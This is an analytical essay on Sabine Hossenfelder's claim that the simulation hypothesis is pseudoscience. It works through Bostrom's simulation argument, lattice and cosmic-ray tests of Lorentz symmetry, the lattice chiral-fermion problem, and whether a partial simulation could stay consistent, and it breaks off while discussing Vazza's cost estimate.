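# Hossenfelder's charge that the simulation hypothesis is pseudoscience

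## Bostrom's simulation argument and Hossenfelder's charge

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation made by some intelligence. If it is true, the world we see, including our own brains, exists because a machine in some other level of reality is running a program. Philosophers have long discussed related possibilities. Descartes imagined a demon who fed him false experiences, and later writers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat. These stories show only that we cannot be completely certain about the outside world, which we can accept without changing how we live. The simulation hypothesis owes much of its present fame to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who offered a positive reason for taking it seriously in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), published in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. His argument became well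 known outside philosophy. Elon Musk has said that we are most likely in a simulation, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has put the odds at better than even.

In February 2021 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder answered with a blog post and a video, "The Simulation Hypothesis is Pseudoscience". In her view, people who believe the hypothesis ignore how hard it is to reproduce known physics with any program, and so believe it on faith. Part of her disagreement with Bostrom is over what he concluded and what he assumed, so his argument comes first.

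### The three propositions

Bostrom begins by supposing that the world is roughly as science describes it, and asks what a far more advanced civilisation could do with its computers. It might run ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of its own evolutionary history, or variants of that history, with conscious inhabitants. Bostrom calls a civilisation at this level "posthuman". In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) loosely define this as the stage at which a civilisation has developed the technologies we can already see are physically feasible, powerful simulation technology in particular.

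The simulation argument is Bostrom's case that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many ancestor-simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Only the third is the simulation hypothesis.

Bostrom's argument depends mainly on two assumptions. One is substrate independence, the view that a mind does not need biological neurons and could run on a suitable computer. Bostrom took this view for granted in *The Simulation Argument* (May 2003), an article for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, and described it as widely, though not universally, accepted among cognitive scientists and philosophers of mind.

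The other assumption is that posthuman computers would have more than enough power to run such simulations. In the original paper, Bostrom estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet, built with molecular-scale engineering of kinds that futurists had already designed on paper, might perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating the entire mental history of humankind would therefore take at most about a millionth of the machine's capacity for one second, and a civilisation might own millions of such machines.

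That estimate covers minds, which also need surroundings. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) called it definitely infeasible to simulate every object down to the subatomic level. A full simulation would compute the physics of the whole universe in detail. Bostrom had in mind a partial simulation, in which the simulators, whoever built and runs the supposed simulation, compute only what its inhabitants need to find their world convincing.

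### The arithmetic

Bostrom turns these assumptions into a fraction:

f_sim = (f_P · f_I · N_I) / (f_P · f_I · N_I + 1)

Here f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations. The symbol f_P stands for the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, f_I for the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I for the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

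Bostrom did not spell out the reasoning behind the formula, but Chalmers reconstructs it in *Online Appendices for Reality+*. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. On average, each civilisation then contributes H unsimulated people and f_P · f_I · N_I · H simulated ones, because each ancestor-simulation reproduces the whole of that earlier population. Dividing the number of simulated people by the total number of people and cancelling H gives the formula.

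Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that only one posthuman civilisation in a hundred is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs a million. Then f_P = 0.01, f_I = 0.01 and N_I = 1,000,000. The product is 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. So even if survival and interest are both rare, nearly everyone is in a simulation, provided N_I is big. With 10,000 simulations each, the product falls to 1 and f_sim to one half. If N_I is near zero, so is f_sim, whatever the values of f_P and f_I.

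Bostrom thought N_I would be enormous because computing power would be so plentiful. If so, f_sim can stay low only if f_P or f_I is tiny, which gives his three options.

Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to the probability that you are one of them. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other evidence, your confidence that you live in one should be x. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) defends this step against the objection that we might belong to an early generation, before anybody has built a simulation. That is possible, but if everyone with experiences like ours guessed it, almost everyone would be wrong.

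Some philosophers reject the principle. Brian Weatherson pointed out that a person who really sees a table may have evidence that a simulated counterpart lacks, even if their experiences are identical. Chalmers replies that if you know nine in ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms, you should be 90% confident that the one in front of you is a hologram, even if it is a real zebra. That reasoning seems right to me, whether or not the observer is simulated. Hossenfelder does not contest this step.

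The formula had a bug, which Bostrom and Kulczycki reported eight years later. It uses a single average population, H, for all civilisations, but those that die out might have far more people than those that go on to run simulations. For example, suppose one civilisation has 990 billion people and never becomes posthuman, while another has 10 billion, becomes posthuman and simulates its history once. The formula then implies that a third of all these people live in a simulation, but the true share is about 1%.

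Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that a limit of one million is enough. The second compares only people at our own point in history, for instance those born a certain number of births away from the first one-megahertz processor. Every history that gets that far contains exactly one person in each such position, whatever its total population. Either repair looks adequate, and neither affects Hossenfelder's objection.

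### The argument is not the hypothesis

Bostrom says in the FAQ that one can accept his argument and reject the simulation hypothesis. Someone who expects humanity to destroy itself soon can conclude that the first proposition is true. Someone who thinks posthuman civilisations would find ancestor-simulations cruel or boring can conclude that the second is true.

Bostrom has never been as confident in the hypothesis as his reputation suggests. In *Why Make a Matrix?* he wrote that the probability might well be below 50% and that something like 20% would be reasonable. Bostrom (2009) wrote in *The Simulation Argument: some explanations* that he does not argue that we are simulated and believes that we probably are not. The 2025 FAQ assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but gives no number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. Harris, in *The Simulation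 Argument Reconsidered*, cites Chalmers for a similar figure of roughly 25%.

These are still large numbers for so strange a claim, and they do not follow from the formula. Bostrom observes that we lack strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions, then divides his confidence among them. The argument is meant to show that these three are the only possibilities.

Bostrom's argument works only if its premise about technology is sound, and that premise is empirical. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, finds it odd that Bostrom trusts our evidence about the physical limits of computation while asking us to doubt whether we are physical creatures of the kind we seem to be. Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, his third proposition is already true, and if we are not, we can take our evidence about computers at face value and the argument runs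 as before. This answer seems fair, but it means that the feasibility of simulations has to be judged by the physics we actually observe, which matters for the dispute with Hossenfelder.

### Hossenfelder's case

Hossenfelder released her post and video on the weekend of 13–14 February 2021. She was then a theoretical physicist at the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies, according to Robitzki's Futurism news report, *Physicist Trashes Simulation Theory, Says It's Basically a Religion*. Big Think republished the transcript that April.

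Hossenfelder (2021) begins by granting that one could say the universe is computing the laws of nature, since for all we know those laws are mathematical. She finds this terminology a little weird but not controversial. She objects to adding a second level of reality, where someone controls what we take to be the laws of nature or even interferes with them, an idea that reminds her of religion.

She then reduces Bostrom's argument to a conditional. If there are many civilisations, and they build computers that run simulations of conscious beings, then simulated beings greatly outnumber real ones and you probably live in a simulation. She says there may be no other civilisations, or they may have no interest in simulations, but she leaves both possibilities aside because she sees no good evidence either way. Bostrom says nearly the same about them.

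Hossenfelder also does not share some critics' complaint that Bostrom merely assumes a computer could be conscious. She argues that, as far as anyone knows, consciousness is a property of certain systems that process large amounts of information, and that it doesn't much matter whether they use neurons or transistors. In her view, anyone who thinks simulated consciousness is impossible therefore needs to explain why.

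Hossenfelder objects first that Bostrom has to assume a programmer could reproduce all our observations with an underlying algorithm different from the known laws of physics, which physicists have confirmed to extremely high precision. Nobody knows how to do this for general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) together with the Standard Model (the accepted theory of the known elementary particles and of every force except gravity). She also objects that Bostrom needs a program that supplies detail only where somebody is looking, and that he does not explain what kind of code could do this without ever producing an inconsistency we could observe.

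Hossenfelder concludes that believers make very big assumptions about what a computer can reproduce and do not explain how it would work. The hypothesis may still be true, but she says you would have to believe it "because you have faith, not because you have logic on ...".

SelfAwarePatterns' *The right reason to doubt the simulation hypothesis* (2021), a blog post from the same weekend and one of the first replies, observed that Hossenfelder dismisses doubts about simulating consciousness but raises very similar doubts about simulating physics. Nobody has a program that does either, yet she asks the doubters for an explanation in the first case and the believers in the second. This is a good observation, though the two cases are not quite alike. A simulation of physics has to match a large body of precise measurements, and Hossenfelder can point to specific ways in which attempts to match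 them fail. There is no comparable list of failed attempts to simulate consciousness, mainly because nobody knows what would count as failing.

### Did Bostrom claim that we probably live in a simulation?

Hossenfelder introduces Bostrom as someone who "claims it's likely that we live in a computer simulation". Bostrom's paper does not conclude this, and by 2021 he had said in print that he thought it more likely false than true. In a later book excerpt, published by Literary Hub as *Is This Real Life?*, Hossenfelder wrote that in Bostrom's view, given certain assumptions, pure logic forces us to conclude that we are simulated. Adding the assumptions helps, but a reader could still not learn that we are not simulated in two of Bostrom's three options.

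Her conditional is more accurate than her summary, since "If the first two propositions are false, the third is true" is logically equivalent to "at least one of the three is true". She wrongly treats the conditions as premises that Bostrom asserts. She says that one of them might fail, so the conclusion cannot be drawn, but his conclusion already allows for either failure. Her condition that there be *many* civilisations is also unnecessary. The formula uses fractions, so a single civilisation that ran a million ancestor-simulations would be enough.

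Bostrom is partly to blame for the misreading. The subtitle of his May 2003 article says the probability that you are living in a Matrix is "quite high", but in the text he explains that his argument is not meant to show that you are in a simulation. Hossenfelder is also criticizing people other than Bostrom. Musk and Tyson did say that the hypothesis is more likely true than not, and her description of their position is accurate.

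### What happens to the three propositions if she is right

If Hossenfelder's objection holds in its strongest form, no civilisation, however advanced, can write a program whose inhabitants would observe what we observe. Then N_I is zero, which makes f_sim zero, so the third proposition is false, at least as far as the argument can show. But the second proposition is true, because civilisations that cannot run ancestor-simulations do not run any. Bostrom's claim that at least one of the three propositions is true therefore still holds.

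If posthuman civilisations can't run ancestor simulations, Bostrom's second proposition survives but becomes much less interesting. It was interesting because these civilisations were supposed to be able to run astronomical numbers of simulations. If hardly any of them did, they had to be remarkably alike in what they wanted, which Bostrom described as an interesting constraint on the future of intelligent life. If they lack the ability, we learn nothing about what they want. Bostrom's argument was also awkward for anyone who expected humanity to flourish and our descendants to enjoy simulating their ancestors, because it meant we are probably simulated already. Without the technology, that person can still expect humanity to flourish and has to give up only the expectation that our descendants will run these simulations.

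This verdict depends on the wording of the second proposition, which Bostrom has not kept constant. In the 2003 abstract, the proposition is about what posthuman civilisations are likely to *run*. In the newspaper article, a month later, it is about what they are *interested* in running, and Bostrom and Kulczycki also use this wording. On the second wording, if the galaxy were full of long-lived civilisations that wanted to run simulations but couldn't, all three propositions would be false, and the argument, which needs at least one of them to be true, would fail. One could try to save it by using Bostrom and Kulczycki's definition of "posthuman", which requires simulation technology. Civilisations that never acquired the technology would then not count as posthuman, and f_P would be zero. But the first proposition is about extinction, and these civilisations need not have died out early.

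Chalmers thinks the fault lies in how Bostrom sorted the possible reasons for a low f_sim. Bostrom's conclusion includes some of them as options, while his assumptions rule out others, such as a shortage of computing power or the impossibility of conscious simulations. Chalmers finds this division fairly arbitrary. He would rather say we should be highly confident that one of the following is true: we are simulated, humanlike simulated beings are impossible, or they are possible but few unsimulated humanlike beings will create them. Harris similarly counts a lack of the necessary technology among the reasons why posthuman civilisations might be unable to simulate anybody. On either version, Hossenfelder is giving a reason to favour one of the options other than the simulation hypothesis, not refuting the simulation argument.

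However, Hossenfelder claims only that nobody currently knows how to write the program, not that writing it is impossible. This doesn't show that N_I is zero, but it does leave us in a poor position to say that it is large. If you would give the hypothesis a probability of 20% if you were sure the technology was possible, and you now think there is an even chance that it is, the support you get from Bostrom's argument drops to 10%. Her objection therefore weakens the argument but does not refute it.

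SelfAwarePatterns objects to Hossenfelder that the simulators could live in a universe with different physics, where the program is easy to write. This protects the hypothesis, which she agrees may be true, but it gives much less support to Bostrom's argument. His evidence that simulations are feasible comes from our own physics. If our physics turns out to be unfavourable to simulation, we can imagine a more convenient universe, but we have been given no reason to expect one.

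A large increase in the computation required would do little to weaken Bostrom's argument. If simulating a convincing world took a billion times as many operations as simulating all the minds in it, the total at the top of his range would be 10⁴⁵ operations, which his planet-sized computer would complete in about seventeen minutes. But these figures cover only hardware. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that even if the computers of the time had been powerful enough to run a human brain, we would not have known how to program them to do it, though he judged the difficulty "merely technical". Hossenfelder objects that nobody has shown the difficulty to be merely technical for the physics around the brain, and that a faster computer does not supply the missing program.

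## Could a computer program produce the physics we observe?

Hossenfelder first objects that nobody knows a program that yields both general relativity and the Standard Model. In the book excerpt on Lit Hub, she adds that this holds for any type of machine, and that anyone with such an algorithm would have found a theory of everything.

Hossenfelder doesn't think a quantum computer would help. She overstates the difficulty of simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer when she says that some quantum phenomena cannot be computed in finite time. An ordinary computer can calculate how a finite quantum system behaves to any accuracy you like, but the time it needs generally grows exponentially with the size of the system. A quantum computer would avoid much of this slowdown, but somebody would still have to know what program to run on it. The best attempt she knew of in 2017 to build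 the known laws of physics from quantum bits, by Xiao-Gang Wen and collaborators, was still far from reproducing general relativity.

Physicists often approximate the known laws on computers. Hossenfelder argues that if nature worked like one of these approximations, we could detect the difference, because every known way of computing the laws conflicts with the symmetries of relativity. Physicists have looked for signs of this conflict and found none.

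### How a grid would show

A computer usually replaces continuous space with a lattice, a grid of separate points. This breaks Lorentz symmetry, the rule that the laws of physics are the same in all directions and for all observers in uniform motion. In a cubic lattice, moving along a row of points is different from moving diagonally. The lattice also has a state of rest, so an observer moving past it would find the spacing contracted in the direction of motion and could tell from this that they were the one moving.

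A wave that spans billions of points behaves almost exactly as it would in continuous space. If it spans only a few, its speed depends on its wavelength and direction. Since light of shorter wavelength has more energy, photons of different energies would travel at slightly different speeds. Physicists often write the speed as

v ≈ c [1 − ((n + 1)/2) · (E/E_QG)ⁿ]

Here E is the photon's energy and E_QG is the energy at which the effect becomes large. The effect is linear if n = 1 and quadratic if n = 2. A natural guess for E_QG is the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (billion electronvolts), where physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become important.

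A photon of 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) that crosses two billion light years has about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Planck energy and travels for about 6 × 10¹⁶ seconds. A linear effect delays it by the product of these numbers, about 5 seconds. A quadratic effect depends on the square of the energy ratio, so the delay is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. The factor of 3/2 in the formula raises this slightly, but no timing could detect a delay that short.

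Nearly this experiment took place in October 2022, when the Large High Altitude Air Shower Observatory (LHAASO) in China recorded more than 64,000 photons of 0.2 to 7 TeV from GRB 221009A, a gamma-ray burst about two billion light years away. *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant energy-dependent delay. If the effect is linear in energy, this puts E_QG above roughly ten times the Planck energy, which rules out the five-second delay. If the effect is quadratic, the lower limit is much weaker, at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the Planck energy. *Constraints on Lorentz invariance violation from the LHAASO observation of GRB 221009A* (Yang, Bi and Yin, 2023) included photons of up to about 13 TeV and obtained somewhat tighter limits for photons that slow down with energy.

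Newer results have not changed this picture much. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3*, used photons of up to 3,700 TeV from a binary system in our galaxy. If photons sped up with energy, such energetic ones would decay on the way, and the spectrum would end abruptly. The spectrum has no such cutoff, which puts the quadratic scale above a hundredth of the Planck energy. But this limit applies only to photons that speed up, and on a simple lattice they slow down. Lamoureux, Carmona and colleagues (2026), in *Lorentz-Invariance Violation with neutrinos from gamma-ray bursts*, compared neutrinos with 746 bursts and found a mild preference for a linear effect. Chance alone would produce a preference that strong about 3% of the time, which is too often to count as a detection.

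### The cosmic-ray test

Physicists who study the strong nuclear force already simulate regions a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres) on a lattice. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would see if the simulators of our universe worked the same way. They assumed a cubic lattice and the standard method that is simplest and needs the least computation.

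Their best test uses cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space. A wave on a lattice cannot be much shorter than the spacing, so the spacing sets a maximum energy. Cosmic rays reach about 10¹¹ GeV, so the spacing can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. The number of cosmic rays falls steeply near the top of their energy range. The usual explanation is that protons above a certain energy lose energy by colliding with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. (*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts this threshold at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues give 6 × 10²⁰, but the test needs only a rough figure.) If the lattice caused the fall instead, the most energetic cosmic rays would be more common in some directions than others, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

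Photon timing gives a similar answer. On this lattice the delay is quadratic, so LHAASO's linear limit is irrelevant. Putting the quadratic limit into Beane and colleagues' formula for massless particles again yields a maximum spacing of about 10⁻²⁷ metres. That is tens of millions of times the Planck length, the distance at which physicists expect space to behave strangely. A lattice could therefore be very coarse by the standards of quantum gravity and still pass both tests.

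The simulators might also use a better method. Physicists routinely add correction terms that cancel the leading errors of a lattice, and Bostrom sees little reason to suppose that superintelligent simulators would use the crude version. Beane and colleagues mostly agree. They think only the very earliest simulations would lack these corrections, which would hide many signs of a lattice. But they think the corrections would not hide the altered relation between energy and momentum or the resulting maximum energy, which the cosmic-ray test looks for. A finer lattice would put both effects beyond detection, but in calculations of the strong force, halving the spacing multiplies the computation required by about 64.

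On this evidence alone, Hossenfelder's claim that we could see the difference is too strong, because we could see it only if the lattice were coarse enough.

### Why small violations might not stay small

The calculations so far treat a particle as if it travelled alone. In quantum field theory it also interacts with short-lived "virtual" particles, and physicists have to include virtual particles of every energy up to the highest the theory allows. Those near the top of that range have wavelengths comparable to the lattice spacing, so the lattice affects them at full strength.

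Collins, Perez and colleagues (2004), in *Lorentz invariance and quantum gravity*, argue that the influence of these virtual particles on ordinary particles is not negligible. They define a number ξ that is zero if Lorentz symmetry holds, and calculate it for a simple force of strength g when something cuts off the virtual particles at high momentum. They find that ξ is at least g²/6π² whatever the energy of the cutoff, so making the lattice finer can't bring it below that value.

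The violation changes a particle's top speed by a fraction of about ξ/4. Forces act with different strengths on different kinds of particle, so each kind would have its own top speed. Collins and his co-authors estimate that these speeds would differ by 0.1% to 10%, but experiments show they agree to better than one part in 10²⁰. This discrepancy is the best support for Hossenfelder's claim that the effects of a discrete space need not be small.

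One of three ways out is fine-tuning, which means adjusting the theory's constants until the violations cancel to some twenty digits. Collins and colleagues call this unacceptable in a fundamental theory, and they are probably right. But a simulation isn't a fundamental theory, so a programmer who wanted the world to look relativistic could set the constants to whatever values worked.

Beane and colleagues offer another way to avoid the dangerous terms. Lattice calculations of the strong force usually treat time mathematically as a fourth dimension of space. The lattice then looks the same along all four axes, and this symmetry forbids the terms. But such calculations produce averages, such as the mass of a proton, rather than a history that unfolds from one moment to the next, which simulated inhabitants would presumably need. Lattice methods with ordinary time do exist, but Collins's argument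 applies to them, and Beane and his co-authors say they require too much computation to be practical at present.

The last option is to give up the regular grid. Collins and his co-authors mention work by Dowker, Henson and Sorkin, who showed that a suitably random set of points can be discrete and still respect Lorentz symmetry. But such a set is a model of spacetime and doesn't include a program for the particles in it.

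### The problem of left-handed particles

For decades, nobody could put the Standard Model on a lattice at all, which was a more basic obstacle than the precision of experiments.

A massless particle is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if it points the opposite way. The weak nuclear force acts on left-handed particles of matter (fermions) but not on right-handed ones. On a lattice with spacing a, differences between neighbouring points replace rates of change, and the momentum p in the equations becomes sin(ap)/a. The two are nearly equal for small p, but the sine returns to zero at p = π/a, so the lattice contains a second low-energy particle that the original equations don't. The sine is falling there instead of rising, which gives the second particle the opposite handedness. This is called the fermion doubling problem. The doubling occurs once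 for each dimension, so a four-dimensional lattice has sixteen particles where there should be one.

In 1981 Nielsen and Ninomiya proved that, under modest assumptions, doubling is unavoidable. One remedy makes the unwanted particles so heavy that they drop out, but it mixes left and right. That is tolerable for the strong force, which acts on both alike, but not for the weak force. In his February 2024 blog post *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson described a newer approach in which physicists simulate a world with an extra dimension and the particles they want appear on its boundary. In June 2026, *Gauge field flow for chiral gauge theories on a disk boundary* still called the full Standard Model an outstanding challenge.

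*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) met the challenge that October. Earlier methods could already produce particles of a single handedness, but they left a phase undefined in the sum over all configurations of the particles. Nobody knew how to choose this phase consistently while preserving gauge invariance, a symmetry that the theory of the weak force requires. Craig reconstructs a smooth force field from the values on the lattice, samples it on finer and finer lattices, and adds up the differences between each lattice and the next. This sum converges because of the particular charges of the Standard Model's particles.

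Witten's *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) describes a simpler variant, which Hsu proposed independently in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* (2026). This variant keeps the force fields on a lattice, fills in smooth values between the points, and lets the particles move in continuous space, so the doubles never appear. Witten shows that a computer could evaluate the result in principle. In practice, the usual technique of sampling configurations at random in proportion to their weights fails, because the weights here are not positive numbers and so cannot serve as probabilities.

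Half of Hossenfelder's objection is therefore out of date. When she made it, there was no known algorithm for the Standard Model, even without gravity. There is one now, but it is impractically slow with known methods. Gravity is still missing. Witten's method can place particles in a curved spacetime, but it takes the curvature as given and does not compute how matter produces it.

### Does a missing algorithm mean an impossible one?

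Bostrom's defenders can reply that a failure to find an algorithm doesn't show that none exists. The history of fermion doubling supports this reply, because a theorem seemed to block a solution for 45 years until physicists got around its assumptions.

Hossenfelder's comparison with a theory of everything shows how much the believers take for granted. But physicists lack any complete theory that combines gravity with the Standard Model, computable or not, and nature combines them somehow. Our ignorance of how it does so is weak evidence that no program could. Aaronson notes that the final theory might be easier or harder to simulate than the current ones. He believes that a computer could simulate it, partly because of what physicists have learned about the limited information that a black hole can hold.

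In 2025 a team led by Mir Faizal at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus claimed to have shown that no computer program could produce the physics we observe. *Mathematicians say they've proven the universe can't be a simulation* (Toohey, 2025) reports that the team used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that reality requires "non-algorithmic understanding", which no computer can provide. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable.

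The argument that Faizal and his co-authors make from Gödel's theorem does not rule out a simulation. The theorem limits what a system can prove, but a simulation can run without proving anything. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. No algorithm can tell, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever turn into the second, yet a laptop can run the game one step at a time. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and his co-authors would need an observable process whose outcomes no program could generate, and the theorem does not supply one.

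Aaronson had already raised a different objection to arguments of this kind. Even if our physics is uncomputable, a larger universe might have uncomputable physics too, and its inhabitants could use it to simulate ours. Uncomputable physics would therefore not rule out the simulation hypothesis.

### Simulators with other laws

The same objection can be made to Hossenfelder, since, as SelfAwarePatterns pointed out, the simulators' universe need not work the way ours does. She answers that the problem exists regardless of the laws in their universe, because we know of no algorithm that yields ours. This is a good answer for anything we would normally call a computer program. Different physics could make the simulators' machines faster or larger, but they would still need an algorithm. Her answer is weaker if their machines can do things that no ordinary computer can, such as handle truly continuous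 quantities without a lattice. We can't rule out such machines, though we have no evidence for them.

Aaronson points out that our descendants' computers would have to fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulated would presumably be smaller than ours, with fewer bits and operations. By the same reasoning, if we are simulated, our simulators live in a universe larger than the one we see. They are then not our descendants, so Bostrom's reason for expecting vast numbers of simulated people no longer applies to them.

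In the FAQ, Bostrom says that whichever civilisation built the computer is our "home" civilisation by definition. This definition settles what to call the simulators, but not how many simulations they run. He also concedes that it is unclear how to estimate the probability that their world resembles ours, and says he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid for them.

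Bostrom's better defence is his answer to Birch's objection. He argues that if we are not simulated, we can take our evidence about computers at face value. But that evidence concerns computers inside a universe like this one, and those computers would have to produce inhabitants who seem to see a universe just as large. They can't do that with a full simulation, so Bostrom needs a partial one.

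## Could a simulation leave out what nobody observes?

Bostrom wrote in his 2003 paper that simulators could run a partial simulation by leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, storing distant galaxies in highly compressed form, and inventing microscopic detail on the Earth's surface when somebody needed to see it. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay in the newsletter Simulism, quotes this passage to argue that several physicists, including Hossenfelder, attack a claim Bostrom never made.

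In the FAQ, Bostrom compares the method to video games, which draw only what a player can see and create new terrain as the player reaches it. He imagines superintelligent AI perfecting this, inventing details on demand and patching inconsistencies. If somebody still noticed a flaw, the simulators could edit that person's brain or restart the simulation from a saved point. Because the simulated brains are part of the program, the simulators could also read them to see where a person was about to look.

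Bostrom adds that our own brains produce dreams that seem real to us. This is weaker support than it looks, since dreams seem real mainly because the dreamer is in no state to check them. Physicists do check, so dreams are better evidence of how easily a simulator could tamper with an observer than of how easily it could simulate a consistent world.

The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns distinguishes simulating a universe from simulating only us. The second, he argues, needs no quantum physics or general relativity, only our reactions to them, and it might contain just you and a few other people. He concludes that none of Hossenfelder's objections apply to it, but one of her two objections is about this kind of simulation. A physicist's impression of an experiment includes the numbers on a screen, and some part of the program has to produce numbers consistent with everyone else's.

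A partial simulation does ease her other objection, about combining general relativity with the Standard Model. No experiment so far has needed a theory that unites them. The simulators could therefore use general relativity for orbits and the Standard Model for particle colliders without combining them, as long as nobody inside the simulation observed an inconsistency between the two.

### Knowing where people will look

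Hossenfelder asks what algorithm could "identify conscious subsystems and their intention" and then fill in the details without ever making a mistake. She posed a similar question as a dilemma in a 2017 blog post. If the programmer can predict what a simulated brain will investigate next, she argued, there is no point in running the simulation. If not, where do the consistent data come from? The programmer could take them from the outside world, but then, she wrote, the brain wouldn't be living in a simulation.

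Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. Detecting that a person is about to look through a microscope is much easier than predicting the person's life. And a flight simulator that uses maps of real mountains is still a simulator.

In *Reversible Simulations*, a reply to the 2017 post, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the simulators need no foresight. They run the simulation with simplified physics until a simulated physicist claims to have found a deviation, or even until a journal accepts the paper. Then they run the computation backwards to an earlier point, add more physical detail, and run it forwards again, repeating this until the deviation no longer appears. Hanson expects this to take few extra resources on reversible computers, which can undo their own steps efficiently. Instead of rewinding, the simulators could also alter the instruments, the recordings or the physicists'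 memories.

The extra computing looks manageable. Suppose that simulated physicists find one anomaly a year and that each repair means rerunning the previous ten years. If every repair works the first time, the simulators compute eleven years for each year of history they keep, which Bostrom's planet-sized computers could easily handle.

The weak step is where the simulators "add more physics detail". Hanson accepts that they might have to understand the physics as well as the physicists inside do. If they have no more accurate program to switch to, they will rewind and meet the same error. They could make random changes until nobody complained, but the resulting history would still contain mistakes that nobody had noticed. That is enough if the simulation only has to be convincing. Even then, people in the discarded runs saw the anomaly, so the scheme hides it only from people in the final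 version.

Hanson's worst case is a world whose inhabitants can carry out very large computations that have no shortcut. Bostrom's 2003 paper makes a related exception for systems that people design to use unobserved microscopic events to produce results they can verify. An ordinary computer is one such system, although the simulators could compute its logical operations and ignore its atoms. Quantum computers would be harder to simulate. In 2017, Ringel and Kovrizhin tried to show that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Bostrom answers that the simulators could use quantum computers themselves or "cheat" by generating patterns that merely look right. Cheating might work for a laboratory reading that nobody can calculate, but not for the factors of a huge number, which anyone can check by multiplying them. Hanson says that if the simulators could neither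 do such a computation nor fake its output, they might have to kill the physicists, change their thoughts or end the simulation.

Hossenfelder's demand that the code never make an error is too strict, because the simulators can correct errors afterwards. But although her critics have described what the code should achieve, nobody has yet done the hard part of writing it.

### Is it like modelling the climate?

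Hossenfelder illustrates the problem with climate models. In 2021 she said they could not resolve anything smaller than about 10 kilometres. The physics below that scale still matters, because the atmosphere is a non-linear system in which small-scale events affect large-scale ones. Modellers must replace the missing physics with an approximation, and they get it roughly right only because they can check it against observations. She says the programmer of a simulated world has no observations to check against.

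A comment signed "Sabine" under Aaronson's 2024 post makes the same point. Only the signature ties it to Hossenfelder, though the argument closely matches hers. The commenter asks how a program could consistently work out the right answers to the inhabitants' questions without simulating the entire universe, and suggests that whoever knows should help climate scientists improve their predictions. Aaronson replied that leaving out the detail of other galaxies would already save a factor of a trillion. He added that anyone who believes this should expect the simulation to break down, or need a server upgrade, when humans start to colonise those galaxies. His reply is about distant things, which are easy to leave out because so little of what happens there affects us, whereas the climate example is about things that are small and close by.

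The comparison with climate models fails in one important respect, because a simulated atmosphere doesn't have to match an independently existing one the way a climate model does. If crude cloud physics sends a simulated storm to Lisbon when exact physics would have sent it to Bordeaux, then the storm hit Lisbon, and every newspaper in the simulation will report that it did. Code that generates merely plausible weather would be useless to climate scientists, who need to know where the real storm will go.

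The simulators have to keep their inhabitants' records and instruments consistent with one another. In February 1987 astronomers saw a star explode in a neighbouring galaxy. Physicists in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union then searched data their detectors had already stored, and found about two dozen neutrinos that had arrived a few hours before the light. A partial simulation could have generated those data only when somebody decided to look. It would still have had to give all the detectors matching arrival times and plausible energies, and keep the results available for every later analysis.

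This burden grows as science advances. Each new instrument produces records that must agree with the old ones, and the inhabitants also learn to calculate what they ought to see. Once they know the laws that govern a small parcel of air, they can work out how clouds should behave on average and compare the answer with their weather records. Hossenfelder's example then becomes somewhat more persuasive again, because the simulators' approximations have to satisfy climate scientists inside the simulation, who do have observations.

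How much a simulation can leave out also depends on its purpose. Simulators who run ancestor-simulations to find out how a real war would have gone if one general had died young need the storms in the right places, so a merely convincing world isn't enough. Contrary to what Hossenfelder says, they may have records of their own past, but they can't use those records to check events that never happened. Simulators who want entertainment, or just a world with people in it, can accept far more error. The easier partial simulations are to build, the less useful they are for research, which removes one of the reasons for running a great many of them.

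### Counting the cost

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated what a simulation would cost if the simulators lived under our physics. He starts from the greatest amount of information that a region of space can hold. For a region of radius R that contains energy E, the limit is

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

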